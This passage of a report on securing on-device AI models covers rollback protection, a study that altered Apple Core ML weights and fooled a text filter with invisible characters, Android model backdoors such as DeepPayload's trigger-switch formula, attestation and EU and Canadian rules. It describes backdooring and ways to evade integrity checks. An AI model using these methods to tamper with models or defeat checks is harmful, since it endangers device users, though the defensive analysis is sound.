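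An attacker might try to trigger a safe return to the old version, for example by repeatedly cutting the power until the new version appears to have failed. As a precaution, the device can store the lowest version number it may run. During a trial of version 8, this number can stay at 7 so the device can go back, then rise to 8 once the new version has been shown to work. But if version 7 has a serious security hole, the number should rise to 8 immediately, even though a failed update might then leave the device out of service. The draft likewise says that returning to an older version isn't right for every application.

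Models add another difficulty because a bad one rarely crashes. The belt camera would keep running at 30 frames a second while missing every hole, and nothing would trigger a return to the previous model. The device could test the new model on a few stored pictures with known answers before switching, which would catch a badly damaged model but probably not a carefully hidden backdoor.

Sometimes a publisher discovers a problem with an update only after the whole fleet has installed it. In the Pi experiment, an operator couldn't remove a poisoned pack 8 by reinstalling pack 7, because the layered verifier would reject pack 7 as too old. The publisher would have to sign the clean documents again as pack 9. A publisher can restore an earlier model the same way, by releasing the old weights in a new manifest with a higher number. Only someone with the signing key can do this, so devices can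 return to an earlier model without accepting old updates from anyone else.

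## Changing model files already on the device: Apple's Core ML models

A signature checked at installation doesn't show whether someone has changed the model file since. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues studied this problem in Apple's operating systems in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026). They changed 16 bytes of one model on a jailbroken virtual iPhone (a simulated phone without Apple's usual restrictions), and the model's answer changed on seven of eight test inputs.

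The preprint covers 1,137 model files from the software of iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. The models run on Core ML, Apple's framework for on-device AI, and do jobs such as filtering text messages, predicting when to finish charging the battery and analysing photos. Many of the files are copies. For example, all 22 iPad files in one format were identical to the iPhone versions. A change that works on one device should therefore work on others with the same file.

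### How the models arrive and what the seal covers

Some models come with the operating system. They are stored on the system volume, a part of the storage that apps and owners normally can't write to, and they change only when Apple updates the system. Apple can also deliver variants of a model separately, for instance to compare two versions, and devices download other models when they need them. Core ML can retrain some models on the device to adapt them to the device's owner.

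Since iOS 15, Apple has protected the iPhone's system volume with a seal. Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains that the seal is the top of a tree of hashes. If the volume had only four blocks of data, the system would hash each block, hash the results in pairs, and then hash the two pair results together. That last hash would be the seal, which Apple signs. A change to any block would change the seal.

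The tree also lets the device check one block without reading the whole volume. To check the first block, the device needs only that block, the hash of the second and the combined hash of the other two. With a million blocks in a tree of pairs, it would need about 20 hashes.

The device checks the seal each time it starts, before it runs the core of the operating system. Agyemang and colleagues mention only this check, and write that nothing verifies individual data files when software uses them. According to Apple's documentation, however, the system also hashes data as it reads it from storage, and rejects anything that doesn't match. On an ordinary iPhone, an altered model on the system volume should therefore fail to load even without a restart. Owners can turn this protection off on a Mac, but not on an iPhone or iPad.

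The seal doesn't cover models that the device downloads to other parts of its storage. Agyemang and colleagues assume that these downloads are authentic, and their tampering tests changed only files on the system volume. Downloaded models may be an easier target, because an attacker doesn't have to defeat the seal to change them.

### Changing 16 bytes

The 16 bytes belonged to a model that chooses between grouping events together and showing the most recent one. Agyemang and colleagues replaced four of its weights with extreme values. On seven of eight test inputs, the model switched from grouping events to showing the most recent one, with complete confidence. On the eighth, it was evenly split between the two. The whole weight file was only 208 bytes long, so the edit replaced about 8% of it.

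They also reversed the signs of 64 bytes of weights in a model that predicts whether the owner will use a widget. Every test answer changed from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged".

In the code they inspected, the researchers found no checksum, signature or other check on the weights. The altered files loaded without an error, so the protection Apple describes for data being read had evidently stopped working on the jailbroken device. Restarting the device brought back the original predictions, because it starts from the sealed copy of the system.

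The researchers loaded the models themselves and didn't observe Apple's own software acting on a false prediction. These two models only influence suggestions, so the harm would probably be small. The test is better evidence that the check is missing than that iPhone owners are in danger.

### What each attacker can do

The study classifies attackers by how much of the device they control. A root user has full administrative rights while the system is running, and someone who controls the boot process can also change how the device starts. The study puts an attacker who controls the boot process in the same class as a root user on a jailbroken phone, but the evidence about the two differs.

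| Attacker | Can change models on the system volume? | Would the change survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app | No | Not applicable |
| Root user on an ordinary iPhone | No, only files outside the sealed volume | Not applicable |
| Root user on a jailbroken iPhone | Yes, as the test showed | No, as the test showed |
| Someone who controls the boot process | Yes | Probably, but the researchers didn't test it |

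The last answer is an inference. The device checks the seal as it starts, so an attacker who controls startup could presumably make it accept an altered volume, and the researchers found no later check of each file. Taking control of startup is difficult. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes a hardware root of trust, a starting point in the device's hardware on which secure boot depends, and the attacker would have to defeat it first.

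An ordinary app can't change the system's models, but the researchers think it could read some of them, which would help someone plan an attack. They ran their tests without the restrictions that normally apply to apps, so an app's ability to read the models is also unconfirmed.

A stranger who can only send text messages may be able to fool a message filter without changing its model. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters between the letters of 20 test messages that the filter for Indian English had labelled correctly, and the filter's label changed on 13 of them. This is a serious weakness if the same labels decide where messages appear, which the researchers didn't test. Checking the model file would not catch this attack, because the file is unchanged.

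### Apple's response

Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One described a crash when an app loads Apple's hand-gesture model, and the other two described leaks of internal build identifiers and a storage path. Apple reproduced the crash but replied that "it only crashes your own application process". It declined all three reports because the problems didn't cross a security boundary, such as the separation between one app and the rest of the system, and the researchers accept this.

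The researchers didn't report the missing weight check, because an attacker needs root access to exploit it, so Apple's decision on the other reports doesn't cover that finding. The company could make a similar argument about it, though. If somebody has already broken the phone's main defences, a changed suggestion model is one of the smaller problems.

The study also doesn't cover malicious models sent through Apple's update channels, interference with downloads on the network, or dishonest Apple employees. It therefore can't show whether a poisoned model could reach millions of phones through an official update, which would be much more damaging than changing one jailbroken device.

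### Whether a check at load would help

Agyemang and colleagues argue that hashing each model file when it loads would have detected all their changes with little overhead. The overhead does seem small for models of this size. The filter for Indian English is about 1.5 megabytes, which a phone hashing one gigabyte per second could check in 1.5 milliseconds. Loading the message filters for the first time took 21 to 384 milliseconds. Only much larger files, such as language models, would cause a noticeable delay.

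A hash check would have caught these edits, but the attacker in the test already controlled the system, which is the harder problem. An attacker with that control who knew about the check could remove it or replace the expected hash with that of the altered file. They could also leave the model alone and change its answer before another program receives it.

Checking a model when it loads is more useful against an attacker who can write files but can't change programs. Apple separately requires executable code to have valid signatures. That requirement doesn't cover model weights, which are data, and changing them can alter what a phone does without adding unsigned code. If the seal failed but code signing still worked, a signed program with its own list of expected hashes could reject the altered model.

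On an ordinary iPhone, this would mostly repeat what the seal already does. It could be more useful for models outside the sealed volume and for cameras and controllers that have no such seal.

A stronger version runs the check inside a trusted execution environment, which also stores the expected hash. An attacker who controls the operating system then can't easily alter the check or the hash. But if the model runs outside that environment, the attacker can change it in memory after the check. They can also give an unmodified model false input.

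### Models that retrain on the device

Checking a hash requires knowing in advance what the file should contain, which isn't possible if the model is retrained on the device. Eleven of the files in the study were marked as updatable, meaning Core ML can retrain them. They were copies of three models, which predict interactions, widget use and the bandwidth available for streaming.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same widget model, and each phone retrains its copy on the widgets its owner opens. After a week, neither file matches Apple's original hash, and the two files don't match each other. If an intruder alters the file on a third phone, that file won't match anything either, so someone comparing the three files couldn't tell which owner had been attacked.

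Agyemang and colleagues conclude that personalization and tampering look the same in the model file, but their evidence that an attacker could exploit this in practice is weak. Core ML's update process never writes to the copies that Apple ships. Corrupting the training information stored beside the weights didn't change the models' predictions, so the researchers had to edit the weights directly.

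They suggest that signing models would protect the updatable ones. But Apple can't sign Ana's personalized weights in advance, because they don't exist until her phone trains them. The phone would have to sign them itself, with a key in protected hardware that only the approved training program can use. The next time it loads the model, the phone could reject weights that another program wrote.

Even then, bad examples could reach the model through the approved program, for instance if a child opened the same game on Ana's phone a hundred times. The phone could keep a copy of the original weights so that Ana can reset the model, and limit how much each round of training can change the model's weights. Both precautions reduce the damage without anyone having to decide which changes were malicious.

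### Altered models in Android apps

Several years earlier, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. In 602 of these, or 41 percent, the models weren't encrypted.

Encryption often didn't keep the other models secret, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. The researchers ran some of these apps and copied the decrypted models from memory. The 18 different models they obtained were in use in 347 apps. (The paper's summary says that they extracted models from 66 percent of the protected apps, while its introduction puts the affected share at 43 percent.)

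These figures are about theft, and being able to read a model doesn't necessarily mean being able to change it. Editing a model inside an Android package invalidates the developer's signature on the package. An attacker can sign the altered package with another key, but then has to persuade people to install it.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, tested alteration directly. Their attack adds a small detector to a finished model, which looks for a trigger object in the camera's picture. It sets a value m to 1 if the object is there and to 0 if it isn't, and the altered model then calculates:

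answer = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer

The model outputs the original answer when m is 0 and only the attacker's answer when m is 1. A security camera altered this way would report trespassers as usual but ignore one who carried the object. The attacker can do this without the original training data and without retraining the victim's model.

Li and colleagues triggered the backdoor 93.5 percent of the time using photographs from 30 people. On five common image models, the backdoor added less than 2 milliseconds of delay and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percent. They then examined 116 Android apps with on-device models and could easily replace the model with an altered one in 54 of them, including apps for face authentication and traffic-sign detection.

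DeepPayload leaves an extra branch in the model that an inspector could find. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by converting extracted models back into a trainable form and retraining them on poisoned pictures. This kept the model's structure the same, though a hash check would still reveal that the file had changed. The trigger was an almost invisible pattern that differed from picture to picture. On real app models, the attack's success rate was on average 12.5 percent higher than DeepPayload's.

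Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models from them. Neither number measures how many apps would accept a replacement model, so we can't use them to judge whether Android apps have become safer since the 2021 test.

The survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describes a newer attack called TYPHON, which calculates new values for selected weights without retraining the model. The main difficulty is finding which of a model's many weights matter. The Apple test largely avoided this by using a model with a 208-byte weight file.

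Huang and colleagues also warn that access to a model file doesn't by itself make the model exploitable. An attacker can take apart an app on their own phone, but to harm someone else they must get the altered model onto that person's phone. For a backdoor, they must also get the trigger in front of that phone's camera.

That argument is weaker when the phone's owner is the attacker. Some of the models that Sun and colleagues extracted check whether a live person is in front of the camera. Someone trying to fool that check already has the phone, the app and the camera.

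*Smart App Attack* (2022) proposed that mobile AI frameworks offer signature-based model loading to restrict a model to trusted users. To stop tampering, the framework would also have to confirm that the signature matches the exact weights it is about to run.

### Checks on very small devices

Many sensors run their models on microcontrollers, which are much smaller processors than a phone's. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that microcontrollers have a hundredth to a thousandth of the memory and computing power of a conventional system. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the measures still practical on such devices include secure boot and hardware settings that protect the memory.

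Secure boot checks the software only when the device starts, and a sensor may run for months without restarting. *Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications*, by Abidi, Kumar and Sen, addresses the need for regular checks while a device is working. IoTCloak, a 2025 workshop paper, also covers integrity checks for very small devices. Such checks compete with the model for the processor, so a thorough check could make a security camera miss frames.

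The device can spread out the work by checking a small part of the model at a time. If a model occupies 64 blocks of memory and the device checks one per second, it covers the whole model in about a minute. An attacker who knew the order could restore each block just before it was checked. If the device picks blocks at random instead, it has about a 63 percent chance of finding a single altered block within 64 checks. The checking program still needs protected memory, or the attacker can switch it off.

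*Michscan* (2025) proposes monitoring the device's power consumption instead. Before deployment, the user records how much power the processor draws while running the genuine model in a trusted place. Later measurements that differ from this pattern suggest somebody has changed the model. The user doesn't need the weights or help from the model's owner, so the method suits companies that license a model without access to its contents.

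This check is harder for malicious software to fake if separate equipment takes the measurements. But every legitimate update needs a new recording, and a factory would have to measure each camera's power use. As with attestation, a model that contained a backdoor at the start would pass every later check.

### Proving the device's state before sending a model

A supplier can also withhold a model until the receiving device proves what software it is running. Google's phones require such proof from servers before uploading Gboard data, whereas here the supplier requires it from hardware that its customer owns.

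Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) recommends this approach. For example, a hospital might buy a computer to run a diagnostic model, which arrives encrypted. A verifier checks the attestation of the computer's software, and also checks where the model came from and how its developer built it. The computer receives the decryption key only if both checks pass.

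Microsoft requires both because an approved computer can load a poisoned model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised computer. It also treats the release as a lease that the computer has to renew with fresh evidence. Renewal matters for changes made after the phone has started, like the 16-byte edit. A report that covered only the start-up software would still look normal, and fresh evidence would reveal the edit only if the hardware measured the model's weights again.

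The accelerator chip needs protection too. If the model passes through an unprotected graphics processor, someone who controls the host computer may be able to read or change the decrypted weights there.

A device with no connection can't easily renew the lease. Microsoft says such a device has to verify and enforce the rules locally. If its hardware can't provide acceptable evidence, it should postpone risky operations. For the ship or remote pumping station, that could mean losing the assistant until a technician visits, so the operator has to decide in advance which functions can wait.

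Many edge devices with ARM processors also lack a separate security chip for proving their state, according to two companies in SecurityInfoWatch's *ZEDEDA, SecEdge Partner to Strengthen Security for ARM Edge AI Deployments*. They sell a replacement that runs as firmware on the main processor, so customers don't have to change the hardware. The vendors claim that this reduces the number of places to attack, but the security functions then share a processor with everything else on the device.

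A September 2026 standard called Weight Custody Manifest defines a common format for releasing keys conditionally. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), a computer must answer a single-use challenge, which prevents it from replaying an old report. OPAQUE, the company behind the standard, says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. These are all data-centre hardware, so the tests provide little evidence about cameras or phones.

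The public version is easier to run, but its 91 tests use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors, so passing them shows only that the program follows its own rules. Help Net Security notes that if an attacker extracts a signing key from the hardware, the verifier can't tell the attacker's signatures from genuine ones. The attacker could then claim that an altered computer was in an approved state and receive the model.

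Because these checks can fail, Microsoft also recommends limiting what a model can do. A separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry out the model's recommendations, and dangerous or irreversible actions need independent approval. At the cement plant, such a program could stop a tampered camera from halting the belt 50 times an hour. But it couldn't detect a tear that the altered model no longer recognises, so the plant would still need another way to notice damage.

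## Official guidance and law: Canada's edge AI guidance and the EU rules

A plant that can't fully trust its camera needs safeguards that work without the camera's model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives similar advice in *Securely deploying AI at the network edge*, which it released on 15 July 2026 with immediate effect. For example, an emergency stop should not depend on the AI. The publication is guidance for security managers in organisations and has no legal force. The European Union is introducing binding rules for many of the same devices, but most of the rules don't apply until December 2027 or later.

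### What Canada asks for

The Canadian guidance gives training data the least attention. The Centre advises organisations to list their datasets alongside their models, libraries and settings, and where possible to keep a model bill of materials that records each component's origin and version. In an appendix, it adds that data pipelines deserve the same protection as critical software. But it doesn't explain how to check for poisoning, and a bill of materials doesn't reveal it.

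The advice on model integrity is much more detailed. Organisations should check a model's signature before loading it. They should also keep verifying its integrity afterwards, which would address changes like the 16-byte edit on the virtual iPhone. Where feasible, they should tie the model's encryption to one device so that a copied file is useless elsewhere.

On updates, the Centre advises organisations to be ready to patch, replace, disable or quarantine a faulty component quickly. It doesn't call for devices that reject older versions or expired updates, or that require more than one key. A camera with the simple verifier from the Raspberry Pi experiment could therefore meet the advice on signatures and still accept a rollback.

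The Centre recommends encrypted storage, secure boot and, where available, trusted execution environments for devices that strangers can reach. It also recommends that organisations be able to wipe a lost or stolen device remotely. The advice is for organisations protecting their own devices, so it offers little protection against an owner who wants to tamper with one.

Monitoring should cover the model as well as the computer it runs on. Useful measurements include the model's hash, its confidence levels and how often it produces each answer. A device with a poor connection should store its logs and send them later.

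### A factory camera that is often offline

Several of the Centre's requests are specific enough for an engineer to test, for example on a factory inspection camera that connects to the network once a month.

| Request | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Load only approved, signed models | Try a model with one altered byte, then one signed with an unknown key. The camera should refuse both. |
| Raise an alert when the model's hash changes | Install another approved model and look for the alert. |
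| Sign and store logs until a connection returns | Unplug the network for a week, then check that every entry arrives and that an edited entry fails verification. |
| Keep local protections working offline | Try the altered model with the network unplugged. |
| Provide a stop that doesn't depend on the AI | Switch off the camera's computer and press the emergency stop. |

Other requests are too vague for anyone to check whether an organisation has met them. The Centre tells organisations to vet pretrained models and watch for unusual changes in performance, but doesn't say how much vetting is enough or which changes are unusual.

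Watching the camera's output can also take a long time to reveal a backdoor or a poisoned class. If holes appear at random about once a month, a sound model will report none in roughly 37 percent of months. The engineer would have to wait about three months without a reported hole for the probability of this happening by chance to fall to 5 percent, and the belt might tear in that time. A monthly test with a few pictures of known holes would be quicker, if the attacker's changes affect how the model classifies those pictures.

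Some of the advice doesn't suit this camera well. A remote command to wipe a stolen camera can't reach it while it is offline, so encrypted storage matters more. The Centre also recommends short-lived credentials where possible, but this camera needs credentials that last at least a month, and a thief could use them for just as long.

The Centre suggests starting with one real device and asking what it decides by itself, which inputs influence it, what happens if it fails, and what the fallback is. For the belt camera, the answers would quickly show whether anyone still inspects the belt in person.

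### The eight-country guidance on supply chains

In March 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. It revised a text the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) had published the previous October. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists new sections on quarantining and testing data and on testing models' performance among its changes.

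The full text of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), covers training data in much more detail than Canada's edge guidance does. It advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated computers, scan it for malicious content and poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. Like the May 2025 data security guidance, it warns that a hash doesn't reveal changes made before publication.

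The agencies also recommend testing models against reference data before use and periodically afterwards. They point out that these tests are useless if the reference data is poisoned too, as it could be at the cement plant.

The agencies also suggest training several models on different datasets and investigating any whose outputs differ. This could expose one poisoned collection of belt pictures, but not if every dataset included the same 42 public pictures of holes. The agencies admit that the method may be impractical where the risk is low.

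Two of the agencies' recommendations look weaker in light of the research on compressed models. The agencies favour reproducible builds, in which users rebuild a model from its components, but Liu and Tsai found that popular GGUF collections don't include enough information to do this. They also list compression among the techniques that can disrupt poisoning and hidden malware, but compression can also activate a backdoor, as in the GGUF attack.

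The agencies say that attackers are already poisoning training data, and cite earlier joint reporting and unnamed research from 2025. They don't describe a specific case, so it is hard to judge how common or serious these attacks are.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network. It covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A company that sells inspection cameras in the EU has to comply, but a plant that builds them for its own use probably doesn't.

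The main requirements, in Annex I of the act, include that a product must protect its data, programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised, and must report corruption. This seems to cover a model file whether it counts as data or a program, which avoids the gap in Apple's code signing. But the wording refers to changes "not authorised by the user", so it doesn't obviously require protection against a user who wants to alter the model.

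Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, distribute updates securely and, where applicable, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. They must keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the product's top-level dependencies. The act sets goals and lets manufacturers choose the technology, so it doesn't require sequence numbers or several signing keys. A manufacturer would still have to explain why a camera that accepts old, vulnerable versions is secure enough for its risks.

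These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report problems began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident.

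If an intruder put a poisoned model into an official update, the manufacturer would probably have to report it as a severe incident. A few false labels with no sign of an attack probably wouldn't qualify. The deadline is less strict in practice for offline devices, because the manufacturer may not learn of the problem until someone collects the logs.

How far the act applies to training is less clear. It covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but not the security of the manufacturer's whole network. A camera can run without the server that trains its next model, so that server may fall outside the act. However, SpringLex's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) includes a general duty to design, develop and produce products with security appropriate to their risks. Training a model is part of developing the product, so a regulator could reasonably use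 this duty to ask how the manufacturer protected its training data.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning directly, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that put the systems on the market) must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. The act uses the term "model poisoning" in its broader sense, for attacks on pretrained components.

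The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty because standards and national authorities weren't ready. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as certain medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

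The belt camera would count as high-risk by the product route only if it were a product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Under the amendment, AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control has no safety function. But a camera that stops the belt before it rips might have one, because the definition covers risks to property as well as people.

Even then, Article 15 would probably not apply directly, because the amendment moved machinery to a group of products that sector laws regulate instead. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

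A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Signing the model file alone therefore shouldn't satisfy the duty to address data poisoning.

### Approval before sale: cars

Carmakers must follow a stricter procedure under two United Nations regulations, R155 on cybersecurity and R156 on software updates. They must get approval from an authority before selling a new type of car. The EU has applied the regulations to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles that these approval rules cover.

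Under R155, the authority examines how the manufacturer manages security across development, production and use, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each type of car, test its protections and report at least once a year on the attacks it has observed. The regulation's list of threats includes stolen signing keys and software that someone altered before an otherwise sound update process began. A poisoned driver-assistance model arguably fits the second description, although the list doesn't mention training data.

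R156 covers software updates after a car is sold. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, record which software each car has, and ensure that a failed update leaves the car with its previous version or in a safe state. It must also assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If a new braking model does, the manufacturer may need further approval before sending it out.

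This lets an outsider object before a model is used on the road. But the authority mostly judges processes, documents and test results, which are unlikely to reveal a hidden backdoor.

### When a retrained model counts as a new product

Under both EU acts, much depends on whether a change is a "substantial modification". Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission issues first draft guidance* explains that, under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product changed in this way counts as newly placed on the market, and whoever makes or commissions the change becomes the product's manufacturer.

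The European Commission published final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to rely on it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* says a software update usually isn't a substantial modification if it neither changes the product's intended purpose nor introduces new security risks. A security update can still count as a substantial modification.

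If a camera company retrains its model on more pictures of holes and changes nothing else, that is probably an ordinary update. If the new version can also stop the belt, its intended purpose has probably changed. A new feature that accepts outside input might also be more than an ordinary update, because it gives attackers another way in.

This test doesn't work well for hidden poisoning, because a manufacturer who hasn't found the poison will in good faith classify the update as routine, even though the poisoned model introduces a new risk.

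Under the AI Act, a change to a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider described it in the first assessment and the system stays within the limits set there. A camera company could specify the kinds of pictures it will add, the minimum accuracy and the tests for each new version. These limits control ordinary retraining, but a backdoored model could meet all of them.

Providers have little official help in setting such limits. In June 2026, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

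The answer also affects older products. A company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting those rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The amendment doesn't specify whether new weights in an otherwise identical camera count as a change of design. If they don't, a manufacturer could replace the AI model several times without having to meet Article 15.

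### Who answers for a poisoned upstream model

A camera company may build its product on a free model that somebody else poisoned. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company remains responsible for the finished camera and must take due care when it chooses outside components.

The model's developer may have few or no duties. An open-source component intended for other companies' products falls under the act's full manufacturer rules only if its developer makes money from it. Organisations that support such software over the long term have lighter duties. It is unclear how well this exemption fits AI models, because the act defines open-source software by openly shared source code, and many developers publish a model's weights but keep the training data and code secret.

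In *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy explains that a distributor, importer or user can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act by putting its name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. The provider and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source components are generally exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

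These rules determine who has to deal with regulators, but not who ultimately pays for the damage. A company that buys a model can negotiate who pays in its contract, but one that downloads a model for free usually has no one to negotiate with. The eight agencies recommend putting security duties and audit rights into contracts, which helps only if there is a supplier willing to agree to them.

### What would count as evidence of clean data

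Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 limits how much poisoned data may go undetected or specifies a test that the data must pass. Standards may eventually fill this gap, but their delay was one reason for postponing the rules.

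Until then, a manufacturer could give an inspector a signed history of the data, a record of which data went into each version of the model, the results of quarantine tests, and the model's scores on independently labelled pictures. These records would be good evidence of careful work, and missing or inconsistent ones would be a reason to investigate. But they wouldn't prove that the data is clean, because an inspector who checks a sample could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents among millions.
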